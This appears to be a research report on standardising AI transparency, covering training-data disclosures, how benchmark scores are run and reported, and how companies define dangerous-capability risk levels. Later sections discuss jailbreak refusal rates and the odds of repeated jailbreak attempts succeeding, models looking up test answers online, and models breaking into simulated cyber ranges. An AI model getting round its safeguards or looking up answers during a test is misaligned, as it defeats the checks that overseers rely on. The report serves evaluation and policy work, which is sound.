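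According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures under California's law were broad descriptions that kept close to its phrase "high-level summary" and gave no details of specific datasets. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) explains that an illustrator might learn a dataset's source and collection period from such a summary, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI is challenging the law in court.

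The same two companies seem to have disclosed slightly more under the EU's template than under AB 2013, since their EU summaries at least name Common Crawl, their crawlers and the period they scraped. The EU also threatens large fines, and developers wrote their EU summaries later, so the template may not be the only reason. The clearer gain is in layout, because readers can compare two EU summaries side by side, but with AB 2013 they first have to find each answer in the company's own prose.

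### What Croissant adds

In 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and universities, released Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. It uses JSON-LD, the same format as CEDAR's records, and extends schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use to describe their contents to search engines. Hugging Face and Kaggle, two of the main sites for sharing datasets, generate Croissant files for many of the datasets they host.

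The file has four layers. The first describes the dataset as a whole, including its name, licence and version. The second lists the files and can give a hash for each. The third describes the structure inside the files, for example that each record has a text field and a date field. The fourth covers how machine-learning software should interpret the data, such as which records are for training and which are for testing. An extension for responsible AI adds further fields, including ones for personal information and how people collected the data, with a suggested list of collection methods that includes web scraping.

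Developers could fill a gap in the EU template by linking to the Croissant metadata file for the exact release of each public dataset they used, such as Common Crawl. Software could then check whether two models used the same release, and rights holders would know which archive to search for their pages.

Croissant would do much less for the rest of a frontier model's training data. Its main purpose is to let other people load a dataset, so a list of files and fields is of little use when the company won't share the data. It also describes the dataset, not the model, so a developer would still need somewhere to record which stage of training used the dataset, how much of it survived filtering and what share of the total it made up. SPDX, the format for lists of software components, already has a "trained on" relationship that could connect a model's record to a dataset's, but the share and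 the stage would need new fields.

### Terms that still need agreed meanings

The EU template defines a dataset as a single, pre-packaged collection, and a developer can't turn one into several by filtering or splitting it. This definition is harder to apply to a collection released in parts. Common Crawl releases a new snapshot every month or two, and the template mentions snapshots as an example of a public dataset. If a developer's public text consisted of 50 snapshots of equal size, each would be 2% of the total, so none would count as large, but if Common Crawl is one dataset, the developer has to name it. Both companies named it, but another developer could argue that it didn't have to.

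Derived datasets can also hide overlap between developers' training data. Hugging Face's FineWeb, for example, is a cleaned selection of Common Crawl pages. A developer that downloads FineWeb would list FineWeb, while one that cleans Common Crawl itself would list Common Crawl, even if both end up with many of the same pages. A field for each dataset's own source would let software link FineWeb to Common Crawl.

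"Public", "licensed" and "synthetic" cause more trouble because they can overlap. "Public" describes who can get the data, "licensed" describes permission to use it, and "synthetic" describes who or what made it. A free dataset of model-written maths problems under an open licence is all three. Under the template, developers should list such a dataset under public datasets and in most other cases choose the most relevant category, so two companies could put similar data in different places. Separate fields for access, permission and origin would be easier to fill in consistently, and each could have a short list of terms.

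"Synthetic" would still need a clearer definition. The template excludes AI models that only "clean or enrich" existing data, for example by adding captions to photographs. A developer might have a model rewrite billions of web pages in clearer prose, and could reasonably call the result either cleaned web text or synthetic data. The vocabulary probably needs a third term for human text that a model has rewritten, with a link to the original source, because such text raises copyright and personal-data questions more like those of the original pages than those of text a model wrote from scratch.

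## Can test scores be reported so that they can be compared?

A test score depends heavily on how the test was run, and published scores seldom come with enough detail to show whether two runs were alike. This makes scores hard to compare, although they should be easier to compare than training data because they are already numbers. Researchers have built templates for recording how a test was run, and have filled them in for thousands of models without waiting for developers to do it.

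### A benchmark's name is not enough

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions built by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on it. A month earlier, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis had reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. The two runs had little in common, so the gap of about six points may not mean that Fable 5.2 is better.

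| Field | Fable 5.2, 74.2% | Opus 5.5, 68% |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported the score | Anthropic, the developer | Artificial Analysis |
| Question set | Humanity's Last Exam | HLE-Diamond, a refined version |
| Number of questions | Not given beside the score | 1,000, of which 272 include an image |
| Tools | Allowed | None |
| Grader | Not given beside the score | GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model |
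| Attempts per question | Not given beside the score | One |

The details of the Opus 5.5 run come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a long public page on how the firm runs each test. Anthropic refers readers to its system card for methods, so the details missing from the middle column may be missing only from the product page.

The table needs two more fields, for effort and safeguards. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting with the safeguards on. Like Fable 5's, these safeguards can pass a question to a less capable model, so some of the answers behind the 74.2% may have come from that model. Artificial Analysis includes both settings in a model's label on some of its leaderboards, as in "Claude Opus 5.5 (Max, Default Fallback)".

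Anthropic also reports its own score of 67.7% for Opus 5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. This is almost identical to the 68% from Artificial Analysis, but neither figure confirms the other, because Anthropic's run used tools and Artificial Analysis used different questions. The effects of these two differences may have cancelled out, so it is only by luck that the six-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about right.

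Even the full name of the test is ambiguous. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version with 3,000 questions. Scale Labs describes a later version with 2,500, because the team removed some questions after a check with search-enabled models and replaced only some of those it removed. Artificial Analysis used to run the 2,158 questions that have no images, and warns that those scores are not directly comparable with its scores on HLE-Diamond. A template would need to record the version and the number of questions as well as the name.

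In a more extreme case, Anthropic's results table for Fable 5.2 lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber in the same row for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. According to a footnote, each lab's scores come from its own set of tasks.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Metrics have the same problem as benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each. Many readers would take this to be the share of answers that are false. The firm's definition is different:

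hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer, so the formula leaves out right answers. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from the percentage of right answers gives the more familiar figure, the percentage of all questions the model got wrong. Fable 5.1 at maximum effort got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong.

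| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | About 59% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | About 22% | About 5% |
| Hallucination rate, by the firm's definition | About 69% | 11% |

Both ways of counting put Gemini 4 Carbon well ahead here, but they can disagree. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and declines 40, while another gets 500 right and 100 wrong and declines 400. The first has a hallucination rate of 60% and the second 20%, although the first gave fewer wrong answers.

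The definition is reasonable, since it separates a model's lack of knowledge from its tendency to guess. But other testers don't have to use it, and Artificial Analysis itself uses "hallucination" differently in a test of legal work, where it checks the documents a model writes against the task's source files. A template could avoid most of the confusion by including fields for the four counts (right, wrong, partly right and not attempted) instead of a rate, so that readers could calculate whichever rate they wanted.

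The counts would still need a version number. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used 6,000 questions, while version 1.1 has 3,000. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version without having got worse.

### One format for everybody's results

Every Eval Ever is a shared format for test results, with a public database of results in that format. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (*Every Eval Ever*, 2026) modeled the format on Croissant, a format for datasets, and designed it with structured feedback from about 40 researchers. Each record is a JSON file about one run of a test, with up to five blocks.

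| Block | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, whether they also developed the model, and whether the score comes from a publication or directly from a run |
| Model | A standard name, and the service or software that ran the model |
| Settings | For example temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and the number of samples |
| Results | The score, the metric, its range, whether higher or lower is better, and any margin of error |
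| Individual answers (optional) | Each prompt, the model's output and its score |

Scores can mislead when some of these fields are missing. Two published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. The field for whether higher is better is just as useful, because a score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on most coding tests.

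Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, shows why templates should record the exact metric. The formula is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some evaluation scripts measure length in tokens and others in words. The same predictions by Llama-2-7B on the same text give a perplexity of 5.47 with length in tokens and 8.79 with length in words. A reader who knows both lengths can convert one figure into the other, so recording the unit and both lengths would make these scores comparable.

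Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for the output of three popular evaluation harnesses, and contributors have added others for leaderboards. A validator checks each new record. When two sources conflict, the database keeps both.

By 4 May 2026, the collection had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks from 31 formats. It grew this quickly partly because it requires very few fields. That is sensible for old results, which nobody can go back and complete, but it leaves most records with little detail. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 23% of records include the temperature. The service that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of all rows.

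The optional block of individual answers is probably the most useful part for finding out why scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen tests from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, on three models and compared each answer with the official one. They found two faults that a table of averages would not reveal. On one reasoning test, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score. On another test, the same recipe had selected different questions, so there were no shared questions on which to compare scores.

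### Evaluation Cards

Every Eval Ever stores results but doesn't show which ones to compare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation and interviewed people who use test results in industry, government and research. They then built a website on top of Every Eval Ever to help readers choose which results to compare, and described it in *Evaluation Cards*.

The site gives every score a path with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite (a published bundle of tests), the benchmark itself, a split (a part of the benchmark) and the metric. Reuel and colleagues use the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" as an example. MATH is a large set of competition problems. The full path goes from the MATH family to the Artificial Analysis composite, then to MATH-500 (a selection of 500 problems), its advanced problems and accuracy. The score therefore covers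 only the advanced problems in MATH-500, not all of MATH as the claim suggests.

The metric also matters, because it can change which model ranks higher. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Anthropic's table shows Fable 5.2 ahead of Opus 5.5 by the share of marking criteria met (66.1% against 61.2%). But Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead by Elo rating (1800 against 1785), which also takes account of direct comparisons between models' work.

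The site also has to match names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which refer to the same model, or at least to versions of it. Its software first looks up the exact name in a table of known aliases. If that fails, it ignores capital letters and punctuation, and then it removes any ending that is on a short list. Names that still don't match stay as they are until a person reviews them. The software keeps a snapshot date such as "0613" as a variant, so readers can still see which version was tested.

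Reuel and colleagues checked by hand 200 of the software's matches each for model names, metrics and benchmarks. The software was right for 98.3% of model names and 86.7% of metrics, but only 77.4% of benchmarks. They had tuned it on the same collection, so it may be less accurate on new data.

Descriptions of the benchmarks come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a separate project in which a language model writes a structured card from a benchmark's paper and online files. A checking step looks for factual errors but not omissions. A card can also be attached to a score from a different version of the benchmark, as happens in the paper's worked example. There, Kimi K2 Thinking scores 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, but the software attaches a card describing the full GPQA, which has 448. The score and the card are each accurate, but together they would mislead a reader about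 which test the model took.

Finally, the site calculates four signals for its readers.

| Signal | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record has the basic settings needed to rerun the test |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark exists |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and what risks the benchmark's card lists |
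| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range |

Researchers can see which settings are missing, and other readers get a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This seems a good way to serve both groups from one record.

### How bad is the reporting?

The findings from about 102,000 results look dreadful, but their bases differ and matter a good deal.

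| Finding | Base |
|---|---|
| 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed for a rerun | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Developers fill in 0.0% of the basic settings, and outside testers 16.6% | 180 model-benchmark pairs that both reported |
| 98.2% have only one reporter | 49,865 model-benchmark pairs |
| 51.9% contain scores that differ by more than 5% of the range | 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation |
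| The median benchmark has 10.7% of its description | 635 benchmarks |

Ordinary tests have only two basic settings, temperature and maximum output length. Agent tests, in which a model takes many steps with tools, need three more, and two of those were missing from every agent result in the collection.

A setting that is missing from the record may still have been published. Many results come from leaderboards, and a program that copies a leaderboard will miss anything on another page. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes general rules for both settings, including a temperature of 0 for most models that don't reason before answering and 0.6 for most that do. Filling in the fields would require applying those rules to each model. The same problem could explain part of the developers' 0.0%, since they often put scores in an announcement and methods in a system card. Reuel and colleagues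 argue that any platform using the same sources would find the same gaps, but a platform that also read the methodology pages might not. Checking a few hundred records against the original publications would show how many of the missing settings were never disclosed.

The two settings are also an odd minimum to require for current models. Reporting them would not have revealed the differences between the scores for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which came from tools, question sets and possibly graders. A result could therefore pass the reproducibility check even if none of these were reported.

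The figure of 98.2% is probably closer to the truth, but the database is incomplete, and when the matching software fails to recognise two names for the same benchmark, it counts one result with two reporters as two results with one reporter each. Such errors would have to be very common for the true figure to be reassuring. When a result has only one reporter, that reporter is the developer in 15.1% of cases for agent tests and 0.8% for public safety benchmarks, which don't include companies' private tests for dangerous capabilities.

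The 51.9% is the finding most likely to mislead, because it covers only the 181 groups in which different organisations' scores could be compared on one metric. Of the about 900 pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2% contain a divergent score. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 166 models had scores from several organisations, and only six of those models had divergent scores. One of the six is "Llama 3.2", with 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one.

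The 5% threshold isn't adjusted for chance variation, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a test, has 30 problems. If two runs of the same model differ by two problems, their scores are 6.7 points apart, and the site would flag them. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, a four-point gap is about 480 questions and almost certainly reflects a real difference, but the site wouldn't flag it. A better check would compare the gap with the margin of error for each test. NIST published a statistical method for estimating those margins in AI 800-3 and tried it on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks.

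Published scores can look much more reliable when a comparison allows for chance. The research group Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight models released between 2023 and 2025, one from each developer, and compared its results with the published scores. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the largest was 2.8 points. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but the average difference was under one point. The margins of error were too wide to detect a small amount of exaggeration, and GPQA Diamond is a simple multiple-choice test with little room for differences in set-up. Even so, the results are decent evidence that developers don't usually make their scores up, and that many of the large gaps come from how people run the tests.

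The 10.7% for benchmark descriptions mostly reflects the coverage of Auto-BenchmarkCards. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card, so the median benchmark doesn't have one. Among the benchmarks with scores for GPT-5, descriptions are 93% complete for those with cards and 11% complete for the rest. Many of the missing descriptions may be in papers that the software hasn't yet processed.

### Official guidance for evaluators

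The US government has started to write guidance on what good testing involves. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft called AI 800-2 and said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends ways to design benchmark tests and report the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary and argues for measuring how reliably agents perform.

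Guidance would help most for agents, because the Evaluation Cards collection has no complete settings for them. An international best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026) excludes agent tests from its scope and refers readers to AI 800-2, among other sources. The document says that such tests must address the agent's reliability, the design of its scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and take steps) and the set-up of its sandbox (the closed environment where it works). Scaffold design and sandbox set-up could quite easily become fields in a template, but reliability is a result and would need repeated runs.

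### What a complete record leaves unsolved

A template can deal with hidden differences in set-up. If each score for Humanity's Last Exam came with its question set, tools, effort setting and grader, software could find scores with matching set-ups and block rankings of scores obtained with tools against scores obtained without them. This would be a large improvement, and most of the fields are easy to fill in because whoever ran the test already has the information.

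Documentation can't make scores from different set-ups comparable. The data company Surge AI created GDP.pdf to test how well models read long documents. It gives each model the raw file. Artificial Analysis also runs the test, but extracts the text first and uses a different grader. Artificial Analysis documents these differences clearly and concludes that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, so a reader still has to choose one set or the other.

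There is usually no standard correction either, although there is one for perplexity. Batzner and colleagues looked at results from CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific research, for two versions of Claude Opus in two scaffolds. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's. A fair comparison would require running both models in the same scaffold, but the choice of scaffold would still favour one of them.

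Identical test conditions can also affect models unequally. Artificial Analysis marks every model on all 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond, including the 272 with images. A model that can't accept images gets only the text of those questions, so its score partly reflects that limitation. This is fair if the buyer needs a model that can read charts, but rather unfair otherwise. Separate scores for the questions with and without images would let readers decide whether to count the image questions.

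Contamination is harder, because the test questions may have been in a model's training data. Only the developer could check this directly, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses the overlap. The Evaluation Cards have no structured field for contamination yet, though Reuel and colleagues plan one. An outside tester can get some evidence by keeping part of a test private. Artificial Analysis did this for AA-Omniscience v1.1 and found that 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. A template could record that figure, but the test was new, so the public questions had had little chance to leak. Someone would have to repeat the comparison as newer models came out.

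A model with web access might also look up the answers. When Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode, a coding test from the company Cognition, it gives zero to any attempt in which a scanner detects this. An entry of "tools: yes" would leave out such details, so the field should also record which sites the tester blocked and whether anyone checked the model's searches.

Templates are weakest at showing whether a test measures anything useful. A template can have a field for what a benchmark is supposed to measure, and someone can enter "expert reasoning". But it takes research to find out whether a high score on Humanity's Last Exam means that a model reasons like an expert, and no validator can reject a wrong answer. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a well-documented test as a good one, which is one reason their site gives no letter grades.

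## Can safety findings and risk levels share one vocabulary?

A frontier safety report uses test scores as evidence for a decision, usually that a company can release its model because the remaining risk is acceptable. Shared terms could describe most of the evidence, but the decision is harder to put into a template because it depends on how the company weighs that evidence and on risk levels that each company defines for itself.

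### From a threat to a release decision

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, the higher of the two levels in its safety policy. OpenAI released the model the same day. The argument for such a release usually has six steps.

| Step | Astra and cyberattacks | What a template could record |
|---|---|---|
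| Threat | Somebody uses the model to break into well-protected systems | Kind of attack, attacker and target, from lists |
| Test | Hacking exercises on real and simulated systems | Name, version and conditions |
| Result | Success rates | Numbers, with margins of error |
| Threshold | Critical reached | Level, version of the policy, condition met |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse, tighter limits for risky accounts, monitoring | Terms from a list, with a test result for each |
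| Judgement | The remaining risk is low enough for release | Who decided and when, with the reasons in prose |

Most of the reasoning in a risk assessment goes into getting from the findings to a risk level. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra succeeded 39% of the time on Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved none of the Elite ones. One of OpenAI's conditions for its Critical risk level is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Somebody has to decide whether 39% on one evaluator's Hard challenges is enough to meet that condition, and a template can only record the decision.

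The step from safeguards to judgement has the same problem. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because attempts aren't independent and OpenAI monitors accounts. A field containing only "safeguards: adequate" would leave out all of this, while the refusal rate and a paragraph of explanation would at least give readers evidence they could dispute.

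The process behind the judgement is easier to record in fixed terms than the judgement itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. A yes-or-no field showing whether the leaders followed the group's advice would be very informative.

Templates also need a way to record doubt. On 7 August 2026, four weeks before the release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. In May 2025, Anthropic similarly applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them. Both companies would have had to claim more than they knew if a field had accepted only "reached" or "not reached". Templates should also offer "not ruled out" and "not tested" as separate options.

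### Three sets of levels

OpenAI's framework has two levels in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or production cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
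| AI self-improvement | Is worth a very good mid-career engineer for every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

A model at OpenAI's High level generally needs safeguards before release and tighter security during development. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified them.

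The word "or" in these definitions makes levels harder to compare. One model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws, and another by planning a whole attack on a hardened network. Both would have the same label, although a defender might prepare for them differently. OpenAI's summary of Astra is closer to the first condition. A record should name the condition the model met as well as the level.

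A risk-level entry should also include the version of the policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework because its models are approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The company paused two weeks of deployment-focused training in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It then released Astra after strengthening its protections. A reader who saw only the word "Critical" couldn't tell whether OpenAI had specified the safeguards that the 2025 version required or had changed the requirement.

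Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) describe the safeguards applied to a model, whereas "High" describes the model's abilities. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a capability threshold describes what a model can do, and an ASL is the set of safeguards that Anthropic must apply once a model crosses it. Claude Opus 4 had ASL-3 safeguards before Anthropic knew whether it had crossed the matching threshold, so a crosswalk that equated ASL-3 with High would have recorded an ability that nobody had established.

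The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, which describe abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company did nothing about them. Every level is called "critical", including the first in each area, so the word covers models that OpenAI would call High. A search for "critical" models in a shared database would therefore mix the two companies' meanings.

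### A crosswalk for biological weapons

Biology is the easiest area to compare, because all three companies had a formal threshold for it in 2025. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold, only a plan to keep investigating. The table uses the 2025 texts. Anthropic has since revised its policy, so a working crosswalk would need a new column for each policy version.

| | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
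|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Known biological and chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Actor | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Model's contribution | Meaningful help in creating the weapon | Significant help in making or obtaining it and deploying it | Help that adds to the expected harm |
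| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No year in the definition itself | No year in the definition itself |
| Harm | More likely and more frequent terror attacks | Use of such weapons | Harm "at severe scale" |
| What it triggers | High-standard security, and safeguards against misuse before release | ASL-3 standards for release and for protecting the weights | Stronger security for the weights, and a reviewed safety case before release |
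| Match with OpenAI's High | | Close | Partial |

Google DeepMind's level is only a partial match, mainly because it defines the actor by resources, while OpenAI and Anthropic define the actor by knowledge. A trained microbiologist with very little money could fit Google DeepMind's definition but not the other two. A model that helped only such people might therefore reach Google DeepMind's threshold but not the others'.

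The choice of baseline matters more each year. OpenAI measures a model's help against what a novice could do with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A new model that is no more helpful to a would-be poisoner than today's free models would look harmless against a current baseline, but may add a great deal compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's fixed date is better for a shared template, because a baseline that kept being updated would let every company's model pass as long as the others were equally dangerous.

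The definitions also differ in which weapons they cover and whether they quantify severe harm. OpenAI's biological and chemical category leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI lists as topics for further research. Its framework counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The other two definitions in the table give no numerical threshold.

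Even an identical capability can have different consequences. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High can't be released without safeguards against misuse, but OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. Anthropic likewise decides what is sufficient under its standards, and Google DeepMind decides what is sufficient in its safety case. The crosswalk can accurately show that each level triggers "safeguards before release", but that doesn't mean the three companies apply equally strong safeguards.

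The match is worse at the next level up. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that helps an expert develop a new kind of weapon, or that can do the work itself. Anthropic's next threshold, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Google DeepMind had no second level. The accurate entries for that row are therefore "related" for Anthropic and "none" for Google DeepMind.

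### A reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests

Companies could describe their safety tests in common terms even if they keep their own risk levels. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developed with feedback from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria and a three-page reporting template.

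| Group | Criteria | An example of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Results that would show a dangerous ability to be present or absent |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions |
| Model elicitation (how testers got the best performance out of the model) | 3 | The safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty |
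| Baseline performance | 5 | Human experts' scores |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Evidence that would have changed the conclusion |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. For instance, a report earns half a point for printing an example question with a sample answer, and a full point if it also states whether the question is typical of the test. Developers can black out dangerous details. They can also leave sensitive information out of the report without losing points if they share it with an independent body that publicly vouches for it.

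The most useful criterion is probably the one on what a score can prove. McCaslin and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, where science undergraduates score 60%. The developer states in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has that skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A template could store the two score ranges, an interpretation of each, and a date showing that the developer set them before the test.

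*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which leaves 23 to count. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met by one or more. No report met the remaining seven.

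The figure of 16 overstates how well any one company reported its tests, because it combines the best passages from all three reports. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met only 5 of 19. All three reports came out before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were more detailed than most. The three researchers also helped to write STREAM, but they let the companies' safety teams comment on the assessments, and two analysts scored most tests independently.

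The missing items included example questions, full details of elicitation and the evidence that would have changed a report's conclusion. The Opus 4 report includes one private test with 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, but a reader can't tell whether the questions require planning or only the recall of facts.

A test's answer format can change a safety finding. The o3 report included a virology test in which the model picked a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the newer model seemed no more capable. The test's creators later ran both models on their recommended version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A metadata template therefore needs a separate field for answer format.

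Reed and colleagues slightly undercut their own advice on this. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so they added human experts' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts' scores came from the harder version and Gemini's from the easier one. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this in a note under the chart, and the comparison is still useful for the other tests.

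McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures reporting quality and should not be used directly to judge whether a model is safe. A dangerous model with a thorough report would score well. STREAM also covers only benchmarks and leaves out trials that measure how much a model helps real people, which are often better evidence. Still, about half of its criteria would convert easily into fields with numbers or fixed terms, and the rest could be labelled prose fields. Fixed identifiers for the criteria would help, since Reed and colleagues refer to the criterion on example questions by three different numbers.

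### Mapping one list of risks to another

Risk levels describe how dangerous a model is in one area, while a risk taxonomy lists the areas. Companies, governments and universities have produced dozens of these taxonomies. IBM's AI Risk Atlas is one, and its companion software, AI Atlas Nexus, links its entries to those in other taxonomies and grades each link as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. The grades make the links much more useful, because a program can follow exact matches automatically and leave the rest for a person to check.

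Auto-BenchmarkCards, a project that writes descriptions of benchmarks, already uses the software to attach risk labels, and the Evaluation Cards site built by Reuel and colleagues displays those labels unchanged. The site also sorts benchmarks into 18 categories from a different taxonomy. Readers can therefore find a benchmark by either vocabulary, but a wrong risk label from Auto-BenchmarkCards will also appear on the site.

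How well the risk lists match depends on their scope. In 2024, Slattery and colleagues at MIT combined 43 lists into the AI Risk Repository, which has 23 kinds of risk. The average list covered about a third of the 23, and the most complete covered about 70%. Many entries in one list therefore have no counterpart in another, even with careful mapping. These gaps are not necessarily faults. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and these criteria rule out copyright and bias.

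Some mappings also become outdated when a developer changes its categories. In 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and the ability to replicate and survive without human help. Only self-improvement kept formal thresholds. A crosswalk that linked another company's "autonomy" category to OpenAI's would then have needed three links, two of them to categories without formal thresholds.

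Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest shared identifiers for individual flaws. Software companies already give each publicly known security flaw a CVE number, so that different people can be sure they mean the same one. The proposed AI Safety Hazard number would do this for problems such as a reliable way to get harmful instructions out of a model. Companies would publish a machine-readable list of the reported hazards they had fixed.

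Shared hazard numbers are probably the easiest part of a safety vocabulary to agree on, because they don't indicate how serious a hazard is. Developers would still need rules for what counts as one hazard. A security flaw is usually in a particular piece of code, but one jailbreak can work on several companies' models, stop working after an update, and work again with slightly different wording.

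### One cyber test and its conditions

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how much a safety finding can depend on its conditions. The institute, a government research organisation, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and lets models attack them. Zero Energy is its hardest so far, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

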